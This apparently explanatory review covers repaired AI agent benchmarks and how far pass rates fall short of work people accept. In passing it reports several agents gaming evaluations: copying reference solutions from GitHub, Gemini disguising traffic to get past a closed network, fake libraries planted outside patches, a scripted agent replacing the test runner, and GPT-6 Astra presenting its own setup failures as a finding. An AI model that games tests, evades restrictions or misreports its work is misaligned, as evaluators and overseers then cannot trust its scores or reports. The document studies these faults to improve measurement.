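The audits also missed many tasks that needed repair. The team repaired 119 instructions that left out something the tests required. Only 25 of these repairs came from the audits, and the other 94 came from a final review of the whole set.

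| Main defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The instruction gives away the solution or test details | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The grading setup or container decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
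| Total | 391 | 89 |

The repaired and discarded tasks make up 66% of the original set. The share of tasks with wrong verdicts is probably lower, because the team changed only the grading files for 223 tasks, often to run fewer irrelevant tests. Many of those tasks had probably graded most patches correctly. Without those 223 tasks, the share is 35%, close to what OpenAI's engineers found.

About five in six of the 480 tasks had defects that mainly cause correct work to fail. Far fewer had weak tests, and the team discarded nearly all of these tasks instead of writing better tests. One discarded task asks the agent to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. Its tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed. Dropping such tasks removes the known gaps, but nobody has checked the remaining tasks with extra tests like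 those in *SWE-ABS*, which rejected a fifth of the accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified. V2's false-pass rate is therefore unknown.

The team tested each revised instruction by giving it to an engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference solution. The team went ahead with the repair only if the engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good check that the instruction contains enough information, but it doesn't show that other reasonable solutions would pass. It also wouldn't catch an instruction that explained far too much.

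### What the closed network and clean container caught

Scale AI also closed off the network after one leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub, word for word, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those 351 tasks.

The model could therefore solve about two thirds of these tasks without copying, which is close to the three quarters implied by Cursor's experiment. The 114 lost passes are almost 16 percentage points on a 731-task benchmark. Some of these losses may be ordinary variation between runs, and the model may have gained a few passes on other tasks. Dan and colleagues summarise a rival repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.

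In V2, the agent's environment can contact only the server that runs the model, and the project history no longer contains the fix. SWE-Bench Pro Verified blocks a list of websites, which leaves open any site its designers didn't think of. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for comparison, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's project in 25. The closed network stopped all such contact. It also blocked Gemini's attempt to reach a source of software packages by disguising the request as traffic to the model's server.

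V2's other safeguard is to save the agent's changes as a patch, apply the patch to a fresh copy of the environment and run the tests there. The original harness ran the tests in the container where the agent had worked. Under that setup, a scripted agent got full marks by replacing the program that runs the tests, without changing any source code. In a fresh container, the replacement program would be gone.

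Ordinary agents had also benefited from the old arrangement, though rarely. When the closed network kept them from downloading a library their code needed, some agents made a fake version of it outside the patch. Gemini did this on three tasks, and Opus 5 and Inkling did it too. All these runs passed in the agent's own container and failed in the clean one. A few false passes hardly affect a score of 80%, but Opus 5 failed only four V2 tasks, so they would noticeably change its failure count.

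A clean container can't remove a fake library that the agent puts inside its patch, so the team searches the patches for signs of one. BenchJack showed that a patch can also interfere with its own tests.

### Why scores rose to 99.4%

Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the V2 tasks. A few months earlier, Anthropic had reported 80.3% for Claude Mythos 5 on the original public tasks. The gap doesn't measure the effect of the repair, because these are different models. But the repair did raise scores in at least three ways.

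Removing tasks can raise an agent's score even if the agent solves nothing new. Scale AI discarded 89 of the original 731 tasks, and 46 of those had defects that mainly cause good work to be rejected. Suppose an agent had passed 585 of the original tasks, or 80%, and that it had failed those 46 but passed the other 43 discarded tasks. After the removal, it would have 542 passes out of 642, or 84.4%.

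Repairs to the checker are another cause. In one task, the agent has to replace an old setting in Flipt, a tool that lets programmers switch software features on and off. A correct patch also updates a sample configuration file that the tests use, and the hidden tests come with their own changes to the same file. The old checker left the agent's version in place, so it couldn't apply those changes and failed the run. The new checker first restores every file that the hidden tests modify. Opus 5's patch then passed all eight graded tests. On the original benchmark, this fault caused 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 combined to fail.

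The remaining cause is that some instructions now contain more information. One task is to make Vuls, a program that looks for security weaknesses, list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test includes an application stored as "Sample.app" whose name Vuls can't read, and the correct result is "Sample". The original instruction was to preserve names exactly, so agents reported "Sample.app" or an error message, and all failed. The revised instruction is to use the folder's name without ".app" and to leave unreadable fields empty. All five systems that Dan and colleagues tested then passed.

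The Flipt repair changed how the same work was graded, lowering the false-fail rate $f$ without changing the true success rate $p$. In the Vuls task, the agents had different instructions and did different work, so $p$ now refers to a different task. Dan and colleagues followed 27 instruction repairs. Before the repairs, every configuration had failed 18 of these tasks. All the leading systems now solve 15, which adds about 2 points on V2.

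### Should the instruction change, or the test?

Scale AI's engineers required each instruction to state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how to program it. They did not edit tests to fit the instructions, and they normally discarded a task if its fault could be fixed only in the tests. Dan and colleagues argue that weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures.

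Terminal-Bench 2.1's maintainers edited tests to accept any correct solution more often than they changed instructions. Buchanan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an instruction stating what the checker expects gives the agent part of the answer, while a more flexible test leaves the task as hard as its author intended.

Which of them is right depends on whether the requirement is real. If Vuls's users need the name without ".app", the instruction should include that requirement. If either name would do, the test should accept both. Scale AI's rule avoids making this judgement hundreds of times and lets an engineer test each repair from the text alone. But it also makes SWE-Bench Pro more of a test of how well agents follow a detailed specification, and it rules out repairing weak tests, because changing an instruction can't make a test catch more mistakes.

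Edited instructions can also suit some agents better than others. Buchanan and colleagues compare their repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with an earlier one released by the AI company Z.ai. Z.ai's instructions for five tasks tell the agent that it can't process images and shouldn't open them directly. This is false for agents that can process images, and may handicap them.

### WebArena Verified and the missing unit

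*WebArena Verified* audited all 812 WebArena tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced the two checking methods most prone to error, which were matching strings inside a longer answer and asking a model to judge the answer.

The agent now returns its answer in a fixed format, with separate fields for the type of task, the outcome and any data it found. The software company ServiceNow's guide to the benchmark, *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, gives the example of counting orders for each month, where the checker converts "Jan" and "January" to the same value before requiring an exact match, so harmless differences in wording no longer matter. For impossible tasks, the agent has to choose a specific reason, such as "not found", instead of answering "N/A".

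The format can also expose false passes. If a task asks for data and the agent only opens the right page, the original checker could pass it, but the new one fails it if the agent reports that it only navigated. For tasks that open or change pages, the checker also inspects a log of the traffic between the browser and the website. This check is less likely to break when a page's layout changes, and researchers can regrade the log without running the website. According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, tasks that only retrieve information may have no such check, so a lucky guess in the right format could still pass.

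Removing the model judge meant rewriting some tasks. One used to ask for the main criticisms of a product, with the relevant sentences from its reviews. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* gives the new version, which asks for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can check that list exactly, which improves outcome validity, but the task no longer tests whether an agent understands the criticisms. The list also leaves out four-star reviews that contain serious complaints.

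*WebArena Verified* reports in its abstract that false fails fell by approximately 11% on one baseline agent, but does not specify whether this means 11 percentage points or 11% of the original rate. In *AgentRewardBench*, experts found that WebArena's checker had rejected 46% of good runs. From there, a fall of 11 points would leave a false-fail rate of 35%, and a relative fall of 11% would leave 41%. The baseline agent may have started from a different rate, but unless that rate was much lower, the effect is modest on either reading.

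### OSWorld-Verified and the cost of upkeep

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before releasing it. Over the next fifteen months it collected about 300 more problems, many from AI companies that used the benchmark. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them. If they worked full time, each problem took more than one person-day on average.

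Many faults arose because shopping and travel sites had begun to block automated visitors, or because other sites had changed their layout or removed a feature that a task needed. The lab updated the checkers, routed some traffic through other addresses, replaced a few websites with similar ones and extended the date ranges of booking tasks.

Other faults had existed from the beginning. In one task, the agent has to insert a picture where the user's cursor is. The harness positioned the cursor by pressing the down key eight times, but sometimes before the document had finished loading. The agent then started from the wrong state and could fail even if it did everything right. The repaired harness waits for the document to open.

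Agents had also found solutions that the designers hadn't considered. One task asks for a custom background in the code editor VS Code. The designers had marked it impossible because the editor has no such setting, but an agent can install an extension that does it. Another asks for double spacing in two paragraphs with an empty line between them, and the repaired checker accepts the result whether or not the empty line is double-spaced.

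XLANG Lab mostly changed checkers and left instructions alone, to keep scores as comparable as possible. It replaced some pass-or-fail comparisons of documents with scores between 0 and 1. This makes the grading less harsh, but a higher score no longer always means more completed tasks.

The lab also blames the way people use benchmarks. A team that finds a fault gains little by reporting it, and some teams quietly changed tasks in their own copies to get higher scores. In response, the lab ran agents itself on a common platform and marked those results as verified.

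### CORE-Bench after it was solved

CORE-Bench shows how one-sided a repair can be if people examine only the failures. Its hardest version gives the agent the code and data from 45 published research papers. The agent has to get the code running and answer questions about the results.

In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% on CORE-Bench with the Claude Code scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the maintainers then re-graded eight tasks as correct and removed one that depended on a dataset no longer online, which raised the score to 95% without a new run. Some of the agent's answers had differed from the stored ones only by tiny rounding errors. When the maintainers built the benchmark, the best agents scored around 20% and seldom got far enough to run into such faults.

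This correction could hardly lower the score. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a model to search the records of both passing and failing runs, and people checked what it flagged. They found errors in 15 tasks, and 20 tasks in which the agent could get the answer without reproducing the research. Four tasks had both problems.

One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours. Another asked for a number that an agent could get by counting rows in a file that came with the paper. One of the errors was a stored answer that gave the lowest value on an axis when the question asked for the highest. In another task, three trial runs had given the same answer, but two more showed that the result varied by chance.

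Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10, which left 39 in CORE-Bench v1.1. The best agent scored 100% and the next four each scored 97.4%, so the leading agents still scored well after the shortcuts were closed. However, the repair also made grading more lenient, which could have hidden a small drop in performance. A score of 97.4% means an agent failed one of the 39 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 87% to 99.5%.

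They also tested agents on 19 tasks from other subjects, mainly engineering and physics, to check whether developers had tuned their agents to the original set. Scores ranged from 84% to 100%. This is some evidence against heavy tuning, but each task counts for more than 5 percentage points, so a moderate drop would be hard to detect.

### The case for keeping a nearly solved benchmark

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to distinguish and near the maximum possible score. If the scores are close together but well below the maximum, the benchmark has only stagnated. Faulty tasks make it hard to tell which has happened, as when improvement in the top scores on SWE-bench Verified slowed at around 80%. Repairing the benchmark can settle the question. No single leading system solves every V2 task, but each task is solved by at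 least one of them, so all the tasks are solvable and a score of 99.4% is clearly near the maximum.

Dan and colleagues argue that V2 is still useful. Cheaper and less capable systems score between 87% and 97.5%, so it can distinguish between them. When every task is solvable, researchers can compare what agents cost and how long they take. A developer can also use the tasks to check that an update hasn't broken an agent, since a new failure on a task that every recent system solves is worth investigating.

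These are good reasons, and CORE-Bench supports the one about cost. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less than GPT-5.4 at high effort, although both scored 97.4%. They also found that agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32% in their answers, which accuracy alone would not have revealed.

Dan and colleagues also say that small differences among the strongest systems are not differences in capability. This is fair for Opus 5, which failed four tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1, which failed six. But GPT-6 Astra failed 20, 16 more than Opus 5. By the earlier paired formula, that gap is more than three standard errors even if the two had no failures in common. They ran in different scaffolds, so either the model or the scaffold could be responsible.

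The team selected 51 tasks as a Hard set to spread the scores out, and systems score between 53% and 98% on it. Astra solves 46 of the 51 and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 30, although the two are about level on the other 591 tasks. The selection method may explain part of such a gap. A task qualified if at least two of five model families had failed it, so the set includes tasks those models failed through bad luck, and their scores could rise on a new run. Opus 5 fails only one Hard task, so the set can't rank the very best systems either.

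### Broken comparisons and remaining memory

Every repair makes old scores harder to use. If only the checker has changed, researchers can grade saved runs again, as they can with WebArena Verified's traffic logs. If the instruction has changed, they have to run the agents again, which is expensive and may be impossible for models that companies have withdrawn.

The same benchmark name can refer to different sets of tasks, which can make the problem hard to notice. OSWorld-Verified replaced the original tasks in the same public location, so two teams could download "OSWorld" a month apart and get different tests. *WebArena Verified* describes a Hard subset of 137 tasks, while ServiceNow's guide describes one of 258. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on 789 of the full benchmark's 812 tasks because the researchers could not download the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 need.

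Buchanan and colleagues recommend releasing benchmarks like software, in numbered versions with a public record of every change. They expect to need more repairs because 12 of the 28 tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.1 had broken after release, when a package, website or other outside resource changed. WebArena Verified attaches a fingerprint of the checker and the task data to each result, so readers can confirm that two scores come from the same version.

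None of these repairs removes what models have memorised from training, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge for V2. Scale AI could look for signs of memorisation by comparing scores on the public tasks with scores on the 858 tasks it keeps secret, but V2 repairs only the public ones. If the secret tasks still have the old faults, agents will score lower on them even without memorisation, so the comparison will work only after Scale AI repairs both sets in the same way.

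## How passing compares with work people would accept

An agent that scores 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 writes patches that nearly always pass the hidden tests, but project maintainers might still refuse to merge many of them. In several studies, people judged agents' work as a user or client would, and they usually accepted much less of it than you would expect from benchmark scores.

There are three possible reasons. The checker may miss defects. The task may leave out part of the job, such as clarifying the request, writing documentation or keeping the code easy to maintain. Or the benchmark's tasks may be easier or tidier than the work people need done. Let $r_{\text{pass}}$ be the share of benchmark tasks that an agent passes, $r_{\text{correct}}$ the share where it does what the task asks, and $r_{\text{accept}}$ the share where people would accept the result as finished work. Let $r_{\text{real}}$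 be the share of real jobs where they would accept it. Then

$$r_{\text{pass}} - r_{\text{real}} = \underbrace{(r_{\text{pass}} - r_{\text{correct}})}_{\text{missed defects}} + \underbrace{(r_{\text{correct}} - r_{\text{accept}})}_{\text{missing work}} + \underbrace{(r_{\text{accept}} - r_{\text{real}})}_{\text{unrepresentative tasks}}.$$

Stricter tests can reduce only the part of the gap that comes from missed defects.

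### Code that works but isn't ready to merge

In a trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source programmers worked more slowly when they used AI, although leading models could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. To find part of the explanation, METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects, which had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts.

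One task asks for a JavaScript function that cuts text by visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes stays whole. The project's 26 test cases check what the function returns for emoji, negative positions and similar inputs, but not whether the agent documented the function or wrote adequate tests of its own, both of which the project expects.

METR reviewed 15 of the agent's patches by hand, excluding runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub. None of the 15 was ready to merge.

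| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only four of these patches had passed the tests, which limits what the result shows. If half of all passing patches were fit to merge, all four would be unfit about 6% of the time. The two projects are also large and mature, with higher standards than a lot of software needs. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took.

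### What project maintainers accepted

METR (2026) repeated the comparison with far more patches, and with reviewers who decide whether to accept patches in real life. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed.

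The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had once merged. METR treats the other 32% as noise in the reviewers' decisions and divides the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. This is the correction for checker errors described earlier, with the reviewer as the checker, $f$ = 32% and $g$ = 0. The corrected rates were still 24 percentage points below the models' SWE-bench scores on average. METR's counts imply that maintainers accepted roughly 38% of the passing patches, or about 56% after the correction.

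That 56% is a rough figure. With only 47 human patches, the 68% could easily be anything from 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected share between 47% and 69%. If the reviewers also accepted one bad patch in ten, the 56% would fall to 48%. But some maintainers may have recognised the original patches and accepted them for that reason, which would make the models look worse than they are.

The tests and the maintainers judged work on the same tasks, so an unrepresentative choice of tasks can't explain this gap. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches help to separate defects the tests missed from work still needed before merging. Some patches did not resolve the issue or broke other code, which makes them false passes by any standard. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. These are false passes only if the task was to write a patch the project could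 merge, and the issue is usually just a request for a fix.

The re-grading studies allow a rough estimate of how much of the 24-point gap comes from wrong behaviour and how much from code that works but that maintainers don't want. Those studies classified between 2% and 22% of accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified as wrong. METR's five models passed about 56% of the tasks on average, so wrong behaviour at those rates would account for between 1 and 12 points. Working but unwanted code would account for the rest, which is half the gap or more. Passing patches probably lack more of the required work than the gap suggests, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a fault in all four of the passing patches from 2025.

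The comparison also assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where a valid patch had failed. But with so few tasks, the true rate could still be almost 20%, and OpenAI's audit found many tests in this benchmark that good fixes fail. METR therefore probably undercounted the acceptable work.

### Web agents on live sites

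In web browsing, the choice of tasks matters more. By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, which uses 15 live websites and a model judge. *An Illusion of Progress?* tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a new set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. At least two people judged every run. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28% and 31%.

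To see how easy WebVoyager's tasks were, the researchers built a simple agent that runs a Google search and opens one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web. Both results come from the same agent and presumably the same grading method, so the 29-point difference is due to the tasks. On the Online-Mind2Web tasks that take a person five steps or fewer, Claude Computer Use 3.7 scored 90.4% and Operator 83.1%. Scores near 90% may therefore have been fairly accurate for simple tasks.

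The checker contributed too, because WebVoyager's judge reads the agent's final answer, and agents often made false claims. Using GPT-4o, this judge agreed with people on only 74% of the Online-Mind2Web runs, and many of its errors were false passes.

Online-Mind2Web isn't a representative sample of the web because it leaves out sites with strong protection against automated visitors. An agent may therefore be less useful in practice than its score suggests. The agent may also be slow. Operator took up to 44 minutes on the harder tasks, and the score doesn't reflect how long a success takes.

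*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later ran the same 300 tasks with 12 models and two scaffolds. The best combination, GPT-5 with SeeAct, scored 42.3%. By 2026, Browser Use Cloud had the top score, 97.0%, on a list kept by the vendor Steel.dev. Steel.dev warns on its *Online-Mind2Web* page that scores can depend heavily on whether the grader is a person, the benchmark's own model judge or a custom judge. OSU NLP Group, one of the benchmark's makers, keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic grading.

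In the 2025 runs, the Browser Use agent's score depended on the judge. Human graders gave it 30.0%. WebJudge, the benchmark's model judge, gave the same runs 40.1% when it used GPT-4o and 26.0% when it used o4-mini. A 14-point spread can't account for a rise from 61% to 97%, so web agents have clearly improved. But it could account for the difference between 85% and 97%, which would matter to someone deciding whether to let an agent book travel unsupervised.

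Tasks on shopping and travel sites also leave out much of what people do on the web at work. *WebRetriever* (2026) includes tasks on specialist sites that require an experienced operator, and its human evaluators found that agents did poorly. Agents completed more tasks when they had an operating manual for the site, so some of their failures came from not knowing the site. An employee would learn how to use it in the first few weeks.

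### Whole pieces of work

Epoch AI has tested models on jobs that its own staff do regularly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of six models on 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements for an employee's work. Epoch AI would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

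In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A checker that looked only for a completed experiment and a report would have passed this work. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to follow but drew a chart too cluttered to read easily.

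Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a second round in November with six models. Two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. None of the six met the standard for an employee.

A model that meets 65% of the requirements may produce usable work much less than 65% of the time. Suppose a job has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65%, the model meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 93% it meets them all 48% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. OSWorld 2.0's binary score falls below its partial score for the same reason. A model could therefore improve for a long time without producing much finished work, and then quite suddenly start completing whole jobs.

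This has already happened with one of the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI drops tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail, and the results won't show how much of the organisation's work models have taken over.

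The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Its projects are real freelance commissions, and human evaluators compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5's work was at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects. The best agent had scored 2.5% when the index came out less than a year earlier.

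Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, but the difference between the two figures has several causes. The freelance projects are much longer than OSWorld's tasks, they come from different fields, and people judge the results. Their standard is also stricter than acceptance, because a client might accept slightly worse work at a much lower price.

Making benchmark tasks longer wouldn't necessarily make them more representative. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. Agents still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they take only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

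Neither Epoch AI's tests nor the Remote Labor Index can separate the effect of missing work from the effect of unrepresentative tasks, because each changes both the content and the scope of the job at once.

### Whether scores still rank agents correctly

A benchmark that overstates how much work an agent can do may still show which agent is better. The Center for AI Safety built a model judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it on four older agents until the judge's overall acceptance rate matched the human rate of 3.3%. On two newer models, the judge accepted far more projects than people did. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.3%. But its ranking of the models was close to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

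One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what such a judge can miss. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, misshapen model and an attractive picture it had made separately with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this.

METR's study gives less reason to trust rankings among similar models. The table gives each model's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long a person would take) at which the model succeeds half the time.

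| Model | Passing patches that maintainers reviewed | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5 ranks first by either measure. GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions, and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. These time horizons are noisy, because SWE-bench Verified has few very short or very long tasks and METR had to extrapolate. Still, the last three models pass almost the same number of tasks, so differences in code quality could easily change their order.

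It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that were the best available at release. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old.

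### What feedback could fix

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches, because each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. The human patches in the control had already been through that process before the projects merged them, so the study compares the models' first drafts with people's final versions. A fair comparison would give both the same number of rounds of review and measure the total time.

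Many of the objections look easy to fix. An agent can add documentation once someone points out that it is missing, and a prompt with the project's conventions might prevent the objection. But every patch in the 2025 review had at least three kinds of problem, and somebody has to find them all. How much an agent helps therefore depends on how long the review takes, which a pass rate doesn't measure.

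A second model could do some of the reviewing. In the latest tests on the Remote Labor Index, a critic agent opened each piece of work, compared it with the client's brief and sent it back for changes until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety reports that this improved the results but does not say by how much. The 15.8% for Fable 5 was achieved with the critic's help. A critic may miss the same faults as the automated judge.
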